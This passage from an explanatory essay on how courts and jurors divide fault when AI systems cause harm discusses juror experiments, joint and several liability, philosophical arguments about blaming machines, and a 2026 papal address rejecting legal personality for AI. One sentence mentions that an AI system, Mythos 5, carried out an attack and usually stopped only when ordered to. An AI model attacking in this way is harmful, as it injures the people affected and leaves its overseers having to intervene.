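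The relevant figure depends on who should answer for an AI system. If the system is like an employee, the employer should take its whole share, and the higher figure, 73%, shows how often jurors fail to assign it that way. If it is more like a bankrupt defendant, American courts usually divide the missing share in proportion, and the lower figure, 27%, applies. Both are percentages of answers, not the amount of fault that moved. No group answered twice with the AI still on the list, so some participants may simply have changed their minds.

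Where the law deducts a victim's share of fault from the award, the third participant's second answer would reduce the victim's compensation for a $100,000 loss from $90,000 to $75,000.

The third phase tested harsher rules. Under joint and several liability, a victim can collect the whole award from any defendant who was at fault, even one with a share of 1%. Jurors might therefore invent a little fault for a rich company, but few participants did anything like this. When they learned of a rule with a fault threshold, their answers crossed it in 10 of 258 cases, compared with 3 of 131 when they had not been told about it. One participant lowered the victim's fault from 50% to 49%, just enough to preserve the compensation, and gave the same reasons as before.

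Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for companies and users who are careless with generative AI. A victim could then collect from the company even if jurors had shifted the AI's share of the fault to a user with no money. The proposal would not help in the 23 answers where the fault moved only to the victim. Businesses liable under the directive for the same damage are already jointly and severally liable.

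### Should anyone blame the machine itself?

The jurors who blamed the AI have some philosophical support. Altehenger and Menges (2024), in *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, argue that there is a reason to extend blame to AI systems that are agents in List's undemanding sense, though other reasons might outweigh it. They accept that such agency may not be enough to deserve blame, since toddlers and many animals also have it. But they distinguish whether a system deserves blame from whether it makes sense to blame it, and they answer the second question by asking what purpose blame serves.

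They put more weight on functions of blame such as changing how the blamed party behaves in future, and do not think its value lies in giving the guilty what they deserve. They reject the idea that it is good in itself for a guilty party to suffer, and they doubt that blame could harm an AI system, which plausibly feels no pain and probably has no desire to avoid criticism.

A system that takes in text can respond to a rebuke, and Mythos 5 usually stopped its attack when ordered to. But an order need not express blame, and the lasting remedies were left to people. If blaming a model changes its future behaviour, it may do so mainly by putting pressure on its developer.

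List has gone further and suggested that AI systems could themselves be held responsible. Assets, financial guarantees or insurance would allow the system or its legal representative to pay fines and compensation.

Pope Leo XIV rejected legal personality for AI on 30 October 2026, in an address to a meeting organised by the Pontifical Academy for Life. In the address, *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita* (Leo XIV, 2026), he argues that machines have no body or experience, feel neither joy nor pain, and don't know from within what responsibility means. He also argues that granting AI systems rights or legal personality could obscure human responsibility and leave injured people facing what the English text calls "a faceless entity". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who was in the audience, reproduces and endorses that text in *Report from the Vatican*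 (2026).

The first reason counts against the idea that a machine deserves blame, and Altehenger and Menges could accept much of it. It does not settle whether a machine could have legal standing, because courts hold companies liable even though companies feel nothing either.

The second reason matters more for the law. Insurance would partly address it by giving the victim someone to collect from. But if a manufacturer could limit its liability by giving each robot a fixed fund, it would have less reason to prevent accidents that cost more than the fund contained. The directive forbids contracts and national laws from setting such limits on what a manufacturer owes an injured person.

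Legal shares of fault have a fixed total, as in the Tesla verdict, so any share a court gave to a machine would reduce someone else's. If the machine could not pay, the victim might lose that part of the compensation. Ordinary blame has no fixed total, as Carro and Lagnado's experiment with a careless developer showed. Someone can therefore agree with Altehenger and Menges that blaming a machine sometimes makes sense and still want courts to divide fault only among people and companies.
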